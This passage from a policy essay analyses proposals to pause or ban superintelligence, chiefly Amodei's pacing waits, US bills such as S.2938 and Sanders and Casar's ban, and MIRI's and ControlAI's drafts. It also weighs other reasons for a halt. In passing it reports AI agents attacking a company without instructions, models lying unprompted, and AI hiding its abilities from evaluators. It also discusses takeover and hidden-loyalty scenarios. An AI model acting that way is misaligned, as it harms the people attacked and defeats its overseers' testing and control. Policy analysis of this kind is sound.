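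Agreeing on a speed limit has been harder. In October Altman explained to his staff three proposals the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that getting every leading developer to agree on one would be difficult. The developers would first need a common measure of progress. OpenAI's prediction-error figures are a candidate, but they come from a test sample of OpenAI's own code, which rivals can't use unless OpenAI shares it. The figures also leave out improvements from post-training, so a company could slow down on this measure and still produce much more capable models.

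On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which calls for legislation that would let evaluators from the government or licensed firms block a model's release or even its training. Developers could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety, and would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help develop the next. Amodei still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but a law like this could halt a particular company's work, much as the Conditional Treaty would.

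Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research can continue during the wait. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also put off pre-training its next model from November until at least January, moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

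Häggström was even less impressed by the 14-day wait. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised the car's new speed to 85 kilometres an hour and supposed that there might be six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, between the start of full self-improvement and the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, far short of the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months. Even that overstates the delay, because researchers would keep working during each wait with the models they already had.

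These waits end on a fixed date, whatever researchers have found by then. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Amodei has to believe that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier to set an example would be unjustified. Amodei gives one condition for a full stop, which is that Anthropic comes to believe nobody could build AI safely. He sets no test for this, and Anthropic would decide whether the condition had been met.

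## What a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

A ban on superintelligence targets one kind of AI, whereas Amodei's waits would slow companies down whatever they were building. Supporters of a ban therefore have to explain how anyone would recognise superintelligence, preferably before a company has built it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 gives little detail about what it would prohibit. Its one-sentence demand calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is scientific consensus and public support. A short preamble lists the signatories' worries: economic obsolescence; loss of power, freedom, civil liberties, dignity or control; risks to national security; and, last, human extinction. Most of these could happen without a sudden takeover, and an AI that obeyed its owners perfectly could cause many of them.

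Such a short text can attract people who agree on little else. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for research behind modern AI, signed it. Other signatories include Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Richard Branson; Prince Harry; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign it.

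The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. "All humans" could mean the best person at each task, or everybody working together, which is a far higher standard. The statement also doesn't specify which activities count as development, so a company could do everything short of the last training run and claim to comply. Signatories differ over whether they asked for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

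None of this matters much in a petition, but a criminal law has to be clearer, because people need to know what is illegal before they do it and a prosecutor has to prove that they did it.

### Defining superintelligence by performance

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, or S.2938, contains an early attempt at a legal definition of superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it three weeks before the statement was published. The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work effectively on its own for long periods towards broad goals, matches or exceeds humans in most tasks, and might be able to alter itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. An AI that somebody could easily modify to meet this definition also counts.

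Hawley's bill would require developers to submit advanced AI to the Department of Energy for evaluation, but it would not ban superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

When Sanders and Casar announced their ban on 3 September 2026, their one-page summary used very similar language, including the phrase about easy modification. But it dropped the tests for autonomy and self-alteration, and replaced "most" tasks with "a broad range". An AI that only equalled people across a broad range of tasks would have been illegal. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model on the same day, and that its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If it did,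 the proposed ban would have covered it.

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September is narrower than the summary. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that, to count as superintelligent, a system now has to beat human cognitive performance, not just match it, in most domains or tasks. An AI as good as a competent lawyer, programmer and accountant would be superintelligent under the summary but not under the bill.

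"Most" is still hard to apply, because nobody has an agreed list of cognitive tasks. Suppose an AI beats people at 90% of short, well-defined tasks but only 20% of long, messy ones. If w is the share of short tasks on the list, then the share of all tasks at which the AI wins is:

0.9 × w + 0.2 × (1 − w)

This exceeds one half when w is above 43%. A prosecutor would present a list full of exam questions, while the defence would present one full of month-long jobs. The result also depends on whether the comparison is with an average adult or the best specialist in each field.

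### Defining it by danger

MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, instead defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The American bill includes a similar test as an alternative to its performance test, and adds disempowerment, so the bill would also ban an AI that could rule over people without killing them.

In Britain, Sobel has used two definitions. An earlier amendment, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, covered AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The bill he introduced in September grew out of ControlAI's draft, which covers any system that could seriously damage British security by defeating or getting round the state, even if it has done no damage and has no goal of doing any.

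| Text | A system is superintelligent if it |
|---|---|
| Statement, October 2025 | significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| S.2938, September 2025 | works alone for long periods, at least matches humans in most tasks, and might alter itself to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September 2026 | at least matches humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
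| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September 2026 | beats humans in most tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| MIRI's draft, November 2025 | could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| ControlAI's draft, September 2026 | could seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the state |

People who mainly fear a sudden takeover should prefer the definitions based on danger, which describe the takeover itself and don't cover an AI that is brilliant at mathematics but can't overpower anybody. An AI could put most people out of work without threatening the army, so someone worried about mass unemployment should prefer the definitions based on performance.

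It is hard to establish whether an AI meets the danger-based definitions. Examiners can give it a thousand tasks and count the correct answers, but they can't let it try to overthrow a government to see if it could. They would have to infer that from smaller tests, and an AI dangerous enough to meet the definition might be able to hide its abilities during them.

### Why a ban has to cover earlier steps

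Criminal law mostly works by punishing people after a crime, which deters others. If the first superintelligence took over, there would be no chance to punish anyone. Anyone who accepts No recovery therefore needs a law that takes effect before the system exists. Under Hidden threshold, nobody can say which step would be the last safe one.

In 2001, when nobody had cloned a human being, the UK Parliament made it a crime to place in a woman an embryo created by any means other than fertilisation. That law was easy to write because cloning a person required one specific act that doctors had no other reason to perform. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to write, because training one might look just like training any other model, with more chips or a better method. Nuclear weapons are also easier to regulate, since highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, while chips, training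 data and programming skill are all in ordinary use.

Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would presume that any unauthorised training above the compute limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to prove what the finished model could do. Their alarming definition of superintelligence would therefore hardly matter in practice. The ban would work as a compute cap and have the same weaknesses.

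ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would restrict the things that lead to superintelligence. The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped to write it, according to ControlAI. An MP can introduce a Ten Minute Rule bill with little more than a title and add the clauses later. The purpose of Sobel's bill, as quoted by Stan, is to prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". ControlAI's draft, the source of the clauses below, opens with the same words.

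### Resources, skills and accelerants

A precursor resource, one of three kinds of precursor in ControlAI's draft, is an essential and measurable input. The Home Secretary would have to name compute as one, and could then require large suppliers of AI chips and cloud computing to record who their customers are, how much each one uses and, where they know it, what for. Suppliers would also have to report any customer they suspected of breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. They would not have to cut anyone off for using too much.

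Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft lists four:

- hacking into computer systems
- persuading or deceiving people into doing serious harm
- getting hold of enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- designing or obtaining dangerous technology, such as biological or nuclear weapons

In each case, the AI must be able to do it independently, meaning that any people involved play only a nominal role, carry out the AI's instructions, or otherwise lack meaningful control. A chatbot that helps a burglar write a convincing letter would not count if the burglar ran the scheme.

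These are the skills an AI would need in the takeover that Yudkowsky describes, where it pays or tricks people into doing its physical work. They also have ordinary uses. Companies hire hackers to find weaknesses before criminals do, and an AI that ran a profitable online shop might earn enough to hire staff. The clause on dangerous technology mentions vehicles and robots "capable of causing physical harm". Any car can cause physical harm, so the clause, read literally, might cover an AI that designed cars by itself.

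The Home Secretary would have to write regulations telling developers how to avoid material improvements in the four skills. An improvement is material if an expert in testing AI would see a meaningful increase. Developers would have to screen training data, avoid rewarding the skills in training, and manage other abilities likely to strengthen them. Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would give Parliament an assessment of how each precaution was supposed to work, with evidence that the rules went no further than necessary. The Home Secretary would then review the assessment at least every six months.

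General progress makes this difficult. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Much of the gain comes from models programming better and working on a problem for longer, both of which customers want, so a developer might find it hard to improve a model for honest programmers without also making it better at hacking.

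The third kind of precursor, the accelerant, is a scientific goal that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research, which includes having AI systems choose hypotheses, design training methods, run whole projects or design AI chips. Deliberately pursuing that goal would be an offence even if the attempt failed. This part of the bill is closest to Speed, since it is meant to prevent an intelligence explosion by forbidding the feedback loop behind it.

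The clause has a gap, though. It covers AI systems only if a person has not specified or approved their objectives and methods before each material stage. The part of the draft on skills excludes nominal human involvement, but there is no similar condition for approving research. An automated laboratory might therefore stay within the law even if a manager approved its plans with little thought. The clause would be easy to tighten, but somebody would still have to decide how much thought an approval needs.

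### Recklessness and punishment

Under ControlAI's draft, a person commits the main offence by trying to develop a superintelligence or to make its development easier. Deliberately producing a material improvement in a precursor skill counts as making it easier. Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary code of practice is a defence.

The draft also covers reckless disregard, because few people at AI companies would admit to trying to build something that could defeat the British state. A prosecutor would have to prove that the defendant's work carried a substantial risk of developing superintelligence or making it easier to develop, and that the defendant either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have.

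The draft makes this easier to prove in two ways. If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court would presume that the risk was substantial. If the developer had also broken the Home Secretary's regulations in a relevant way, that would be enough to show recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. The court would consider extra precautions only if they were meant to prevent superintelligence. A company could not defend itself by showing that it had done good alignment research and expected its superintelligence to behave well, an exclusion that makes sense only to someone who accepts the misalignment premise.

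These presumptions amount to a loose capability cap. Any developer training a more capable general model in Britain would expect its hacking ability to improve. At any court trial, the question of risk would already be decided against the developer, who would have to persuade a jury that going ahead was reasonable.

Individuals could go to prison for life. Companies could face fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, the same limits as in Britain's Online Safety Act. Daily fines for a continuing offence would total at most 5% of turnover over a year. A company that expected superintelligence to make it the richest in history might accept these fines. Prison would be harder to accept, and the court would also order the destruction of the model, its code and the hardware.

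Inspectors could visit a company, test its models and forbid it to record the tests, so the company could not train its next model to pass them. If a model was approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill, the Home Secretary could order its developer to stop for up to six months, and could renew the order, even if nobody had broken the law. The same rules would apply to the government, so the armed forces and intelligence agencies could not build a superintelligence either.

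All of this would apply only to work done in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but most of its rivals train their models elsewhere, and an American company that trained a superintelligence entirely in Texas would commit no offence under the draft unless it ran the system in Britain. The Home Secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban and hold ministerial meetings about it twice a year. A British law could set an example and slow one of the leading developers, but a superintelligence trained abroad would still threaten Britain.

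### The American list

Sanders and Casar's bill would also ban precursors, but more bluntly. According to Reason, it lists six "superintelligence precursor characteristics" and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them. The list includes hacking and the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Roll Call reports that it also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

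ControlAI's draft applies when a developer has improved a skill, while the American bill applies when the system has the trait at all. This difference matters a lot for deception, because almost any chatbot can lie if a user tells it to, and researchers have caught models lying without instructions. A ban on AI with the capacity to deceive would cover nearly every general language model, including weak ones, unless a court read the term narrowly. The word "possess" could also extend the ban to people who have downloaded a capable model to their own computers.

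Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison, and recklessness would be enough for a conviction, as under ControlAI's draft. In their summary, Sanders and Casar also promise the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. They compare the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

Stan reports that the separate pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. Once the new Department of AI had set its rules and the pause had ended, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. But the ban on precursor traits would not end with the pause. A company that had a charter and followed every department rule would still be breaking the law if its model could hack. The sponsors expect the department to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but nobody knows how to remove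 the ability to deceive from a model that understands what people believe.

### Which rules already cover a model of late 2026?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much these rules differ. Before the release, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework, and Brockman thought it might count as AGI. But in Epoch AI's test of research ability, it did not fully match a training method that human researchers had devised, even though it had probably seen their paper.

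| Rule | Does it cover GPT-6 Astra? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | No | People still do better at some research |
| S.2938 | Arguable | It works alone for hours, but the other two tests are open to dispute |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | Probably | It matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's bill: definition | Arguable | The answer depends on which tasks a court counts |
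| Sanders and Casar's bill: precursors | Yes | It can hack, which is one of the six traits |
| MIRI's draft: definition | No | Nothing suggests that it could destroy humanity |
| MIRI's draft: compute limit | Almost certainly | Frontier training runs are far above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| ControlAI's draft: definition | Probably not | Skill at hacking alone does not show that it could defeat or evade the state |
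| ControlAI's draft: precursors | Very probably, if a company had trained it in Britain | Frontier models' hacking has been improving fast |

The British definition is the hardest to apply. The draft requires serious damage to national security to come from an ability to defeat or get round the authorities in their work. A lawyer could argue that an AI whose own maker thought its hacking might be "Critical" could do such damage by evading the police. But skill at breaking into computers is weak evidence of that ability, because the armed forces and intelligence agencies have people watching for intruders. It is also unclear whether the "system" is the model with its safeguards or without them. Customers use the model with safeguards, but a thief who stole it could remove them.

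The precursor clause is much easier to apply. At the pace Narayan described to MPs, a model released in September could manage hacking tasks about three times as long as one released in January, and most experts would call that a material improvement. If a company had trained GPT-6 Astra in London, the court would then presume a substantial risk. If the company had also deliberately trained the model on hacking problems, a prosecutor might not need to argue recklessness.

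### "It would criminalise today's AI"

Del Schlangen of Reason argues that, by its sponsors' description, the American bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are building now, for what it might do rather than for any harm it has done. When Sanders and Casar announced the bill, they said that current models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on their list of forbidden traits.

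He is right about the scope, but the sponsors might reply that it is intentional. They proposed a pause on advanced AI as well as a ban on superintelligence, and they cited the July break-in as proof that companies could not control their existing systems. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs from the technology, Roll Call reports. His assurance would hold for narrow medical programs, but a general model that is good at designing medicines might also be able to help design a chemical weapon, an ability the bill also forbids.

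The law often punishes potential harm. Owning a bomb, for example, is a crime even if it never goes off. People accept such laws because a bomb has few uses besides causing harm and its owner knows what it is. A general AI model has millions of uses, and its developers discover some of its abilities only after building it. To address this, ControlAI plans a self-reporting scheme, under which a developer who had taken the required measures and then discovered a dangerous ability could report it without fear of prosecution.

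The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that supports a deal with China on AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking the subject seriously but did not endorse the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach". Some people who work on frontier models went further. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, backed the bill because he thought superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course.

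### "It would give up the benefits"

In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation of technology, opposed any ban. It argued that the proposals rest on speculation, and that a ban would halt scientific progress and weaken the American economy and national security. It proposed oversight instead, such as incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems. It also said that current AI systems were "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and were already helping with medicine, new materials and climate research.

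The remark about autonomous threats looks weaker now, because seven months later about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company without instructions to do so. The argument about benefits is stronger, but it applies more to some rules than to others. A law that banned only systems meeting the statement's definition would leave every existing model on sale, and people would lose only what a superintelligence might have given them. The precursor rules would cause losses sooner, because an AI that can find security flaws can also help to fix them. The British government is building a national programme, Cyber Shield, around AI-enabled cyber defence. ControlAI's draft makes no exception for defenders, although the Home Secretary would have to show Parliament that the precautions were no stricter than the danger required.

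How much loss is acceptable depends on the No recovery belief. Incident monitoring and audits work when people survive the incident. If society can rebuild after the worst accident, ITIF's approach keeps most of the benefits and corrects mistakes as they happen. Someone who thinks the worst accident is final would expect this approach to fail in the case that matters most, because no one could correct the mistake afterward.

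### "You can't ban something that doesn't exist"

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* makes this complaint in its subtitle. The essay responds to an earlier one by Miotti and compares the fear that systems like ChatGPT will turn into runaway superintelligence to a science-fiction plot. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and was Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that such fears are premature. He wrote in 2024 that before worrying about controlling AI much smarter than us, we should have the beginnings of a design for a system smarter than a house cat.

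Parliament banned human cloning before anyone had done it, so a law can prohibit something that doesn't exist yet. A more serious objection is that nobody knows what superintelligence will look like, so lawmakers will probably forbid the wrong things. If LeCun is right that language models can't become superintelligent, ControlAI's list of skills would restrict a technology that can't lead to superintelligence, while somebody pursuing a different design might use little compute and show none of the listed skills until late.

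If superintelligence is impossible or fifty years away, a ban on building it would still be harmless, because it would prohibit nothing that anyone can build now. The objection counts against precursor rules, which would burden people now, and it is stronger the more one doubts Reach. LeCun's comparison seemed more convincing in 2024 than it does now that AI agents have broken into a real company's servers. The break-in does not prove that superintelligence is close, but it shows that AI agents already have some of the skills on ControlAI's list.

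Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, urges governments to act before another warning shot in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). Waiting until superintelligence exists would settle every argument about how to define it, but if he is right about the danger, nobody would be able to enforce a ban by then.

### What happened to the bills

Narayan made his statement about AI on 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill. He described the summer's incidents and warned that AI could seriously threaten public safety if it advanced faster than people's ability to control it. But he thought thorough monitoring and security measures already recommended by the National Cyber Security Centre would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. Instead of a ban, he offered £115 million for work on AI and biological threats and for a government team to respond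 to incidents involving AI agents, and he promised to consider tighter security standards.

The government was still "exploring" narrower action on threats to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). Later in September, Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter supporting the ban, asked what ministers were discussing with other countries about superintelligence. The Foreign Office minister Lord Wood replied that Britain regulates most AI "at the point of use" through its existing regulators and shares research with its allies (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He did not mention any plans for a treaty.

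That approach would miss all the incidents Narayan himself described, which happened while people were developing or testing AI, before there was any "use" for a regulator to supervise. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points to the same problem. It lists ten gaps in British safeguards, including controls on training and on companies' internal use of AI, and a power to stop a model. The committee did not need to define superintelligence to identify these gaps, and a power to stop a particular model could appeal to ministers who reject a ban.

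Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would at least force the government to face the threat. He called the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents an early warning, and said "we may not get many more". He counted over 125 parliamentarians who supported binding rules on the most powerful AI. He and the MPs and peers who wrote to Burnham also want Britain to pursue an international agreement when it chairs the G20 next year. Stan notes that 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, signed the letter. Parliament set the bill's second reading for Friday 13 November. Backbench bills like this usually wait behind others on Fridays, and a single MP's objection can stop one that has not been debated. The bill had not become law by early December.

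The American bill has not passed either. Casar's proposed replacement, the "skinny bill" on recursive self-improvement, would drop the disputed definition of superintelligence and ban one way of reaching it, and he thinks some Republicans might support that. A day before he called for such a ban, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the pace of 2024 and 2025, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. But Reason points out that "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in the present bill, and that Sanders and Casar never define it. A programmer who uses an AI assistant to fix a bug in training code is already using AI to improve AI. The new bill would have to set a limit on how much of the work an AI may do before the work becomes a crime.

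## Reasons for a halt that do not need a sudden takeover

Sobel, Sanders and Casar wrote their bills mainly to stop AI from overpowering people. Other reasons for a halt would still apply even if every AI system did exactly what its owner told it. But these reasons support different kinds of halt, and some support ordinary laws instead.

### Losing influence gradually

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the best-known argument of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments, companies and culture serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, choose what to buy and speak up, and partly because these institutions have always needed people. A company can't run without workers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so neither can treat them too badly for long.

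AI could remove the second protection and leave the first looking intact. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. A government funded by a few companies running AI would have less reason to keep its citizens educated, healthy and content. Political scientists have noticed something similar in states that depend on oil revenue. The effects also reinforce one another, because rich AI companies can lobby for laws that favour AI, and AI-made culture can change what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose their influence this way, even if no AI system ever attacked anyone.

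So the argument keeps a version of No recovery and drops Speed. Its weakest step is from losing jobs to losing control, since people could still tell obedient AI systems to stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that a firm or an army that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't, so everyone might see the problem but not dare to act alone. Governments have solved such problems before, for example by banning child labour for all employers at once, but doing so is much harder when the competitors are countries. People who own AI companies might also keep their influence while everyone else lost theirs, which would be rule by a few people and would call for different remedies.

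A temporary pause on training would do little about any of this. Companies would go on replacing people with the models they already have, and would face the same competition when the pause ended. If AI took over 3% of the remaining human roles each year, people would hold half of their current roles after about 23 years. A one-year pause that stopped all adoption would delay that by one year.

Lasting limits on use would fit better. Governments could reserve some posts, such as judge and police commander, for people, and tax the revenue that AI earns. They could also track how much of the economy and public administration AI runs, and tighten the rules as that share grows. Someone who doubts that such laws would survive international competition has a reason to want a permanent ban on any AI that can do most jobs, which would cover AGI as well as superintelligence.

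### Attacks by people who use AI

AI could help someone make a biological weapon or break into the computers that run a power grid. The danger here comes from the user, so it matters who has access to which abilities. If a billion people use AI and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder, safeguards that stop 99% of those 1,000 people would still leave ten. That success rate would be excellent protection against bank fraud but poor protection against a plague that could kill millions.

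A developer can correct or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but can't recall one that people have downloaded. A ban on publishing models with the most dangerous skills is therefore the best kind of halt against terrorism. A training cap would also work, because a model that was never trained can't be stolen, but it would stop many models that are no use to terrorists.

How long such a ban should last depends on how quickly people can build defences. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks, so giving them early access to a new model might be enough. Vaccines and better ventilation take years. Campaigners with these worries often ask for narrower bans. In 2025, more than 200 experts and public figures named engineered pandemics and mass unemployment among their fears. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, they wanted international rules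 against the most dangerous uses and behaviours of AI rather than a halt.

### War between rival states

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a state might sabotage or attack a rival that seemed about to build superintelligence. An idea from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why talks might not prevent this.

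Suppose two states are competing over something worth 100 points. If the weaker one fights today, it expects to win 50 points but lose 20 to the damage of war, leaving it with 30. If it waits and its rival gets superintelligence, it expects to end up with 10. The rival could offer it 40 points now to keep the peace, and both would be better off. But the rival can't credibly promise to keep giving it that much once it is strong enough to stop, so the weaker state attacks.

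A halt that both sides could check would solve the problem by keeping the balance between them as it is. It would have to bind both, because if only the side in the lead paused, it would come to fear the other. The halt would not require proof that AI is safe, and the two sides could end it once they trusted each other to share the results. The argument holds even if superintelligence is impossible, as long as leaders believe in it strongly enough to go to war.

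### Too much power in a few hands

In August 1991 a coup in Moscow failed, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a leader with AI soldiers and officials would not need to persuade people to obey. They add that someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that governments later came to depend on, or keep the strongest AI abilities for a small group.

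A general halt to training doesn't address this very well. It could make matters worse if, like some of the drafts, it let a single laboratory exceed the cap. Davidson and colleagues prefer rules for the AI systems themselves, outside checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most advanced AI capabilities. A ban on AI that can replace soldiers and police would be closer to a halt, and governments would have to agree to be bound by it.

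A work-in-progress note from Forethought proposes a short pause to settle many such questions together. The United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts judged that an intelligence explosion was beginning. Countries that also paused, and let others verify it, could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties on new weapons, democracy once armies are automated, people's income once work is automated, resources in space, and the rights of digital beings.

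Forethought wants to pause late, which is the opposite of what follows from the takeover argument. It would wait until the signs are plain and AI can help with the thinking, but pause before any AI could plausibly take over. Forethought acknowledges in the note that the plan would fail if the explosion took only days, or if the leading country's rivals were less than a month behind. One reader objected that people might wait for an explosion that never came and neglect the dangers of gradual progress, which worry Kulveit and colleagues.

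### Mass unemployment

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modelled how automation might affect wages in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, wages can keep rising if some tasks always remain too complex for machines, but they collapse if machines can eventually do everything. Wages can also fall earlier if automation outpaces investment in new capital. Slower automation might therefore protect wages for a while, but a halt of fixed length would only postpone the collapse.

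Employers can also cut jobs using existing models. Limiting how fast they may replace staff, or giving people a way to receive an income without a job, would help more than a cap on training. A training pause could give governments time to arrange these measures, but governments could also arrange them without a pause.

### Nobody agreed to the risk

Some people object, whatever the size of the risk, that a few companies are gambling with everyone's future without asking anyone's permission. The 2023 letter made this point about "unelected tech leaders".

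Consent can't mean that every person has a veto, or nobody could drive a car. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a more workable test, under which it is acceptable to expose someone to a risk if this is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from roads, and the law applies to all drivers. AI development would fail the test if a few owners took most of the gains, or if people had no say in the rules. It might pass if the public shared the gains and elected governments decided how much risk to allow.

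The argument supports a halt until a legitimate decision is made, and a decision to go ahead would end the halt. It doesn't depend on any of the eight premises, but much of its force comes from the size of the risk, since few people demand a vote on low-risk software. It also applies to the halt itself, because a patient who might have lived to benefit from a new medicine has not agreed to wait for it.

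### Could AI systems suffer?

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger wants a halt for the sake of the machines. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021) he called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He thinks a system could suffer if it met four conditions:

- it is conscious
- it has a conscious picture of itself
- some of its states feel bad to it
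- it can't tell that its picture of itself is only a picture, so it takes the bad states to be its own

Developers could make millions of copies of an AI system that can suffer before anyone noticed, and Metzinger feared an "explosion" of suffering. He would let his proposed ban change as knowledge improved, so it might end before 2050 or continue past that year.

The scope of his ban is unclear. Almost nobody trains a chatbot to make it conscious, so a ban on aiming at consciousness would miss commercial models. The words "knowingly risks" might cover nearly all of them or none, depending on which theory of consciousness a court accepted. Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza suggest the broader rule that developers should avoid making systems whose moral status is unclear.

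Patrick Butlin and Theodoros Lappas's *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) instead calls for more research on whether AI systems are conscious, so that people can avoid mistreating them, and for strict conditions on building systems that might be conscious. A broad ban could prevent the research that would show when to lift it. A cap on new training would not help any existing models that suffer, because companies would keep running millions of copies of them.

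### A bill to stop building data centres

Several campaigns of 2026 combine these reasons. On 25 March, months before he announced a ban on superintelligence, Sanders introduced S.4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would stop anyone from building or upgrading an AI data centre. The bill would cover any site that ran AI at scale, or that could draw more than 20 megawatts and had the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Twenty megawatts is enough to power roughly 14,000 H100s.

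The findings open with ten warnings from business leaders and experts, six of them about jobs. In one, Ford's chief executive predicts that AI will eliminate half of American white-collar jobs within a decade. Others concern surveillance and the electricity that Meta's planned site in Louisiana will use. The findings also include Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will "wipe us out". Sanders also quotes the Future of Life Institute's two statements, including the question about losing control of civilisation, but no finding describes an AI taking over.

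Before building could resume, Congress would have to pass laws that require officials to approve AI products before release, give workers a share of the gains and set policies to prevent job losses. Under these laws, new data centres could not raise household electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and affected communities could refuse them, which would give the consent argument legal force at the local level.

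That makes about eight requirements. If each had an 80% chance of becoming law within ten years, independently of the others, the chance of all eight becoming law would be only about 17%. But one large law could meet them all, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any.

Someone who feared a takeover would find large gaps in the bill. Companies could still train larger models in the data centres they already have. Officials would check only products about to be released, so they would have missed the July break-in, which involved agents OpenAI was still testing. The bill does address foreign rivals by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws, which at first would be nearly every country.

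A halt to data centre construction best fits worries about electricity, water and local consent. Its effect on jobs is less certain. In Korinek and Suh's model, investment supports wages, so halting construction while companies kept automating work using their existing data centres might even lower wages.

### The call from civil society

On 29 September 2026, campaigning organisations asked for an immediate worldwide moratorium on frontier AI. They work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, education and the environment. More than 60 organisations and experts signed the call, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*.

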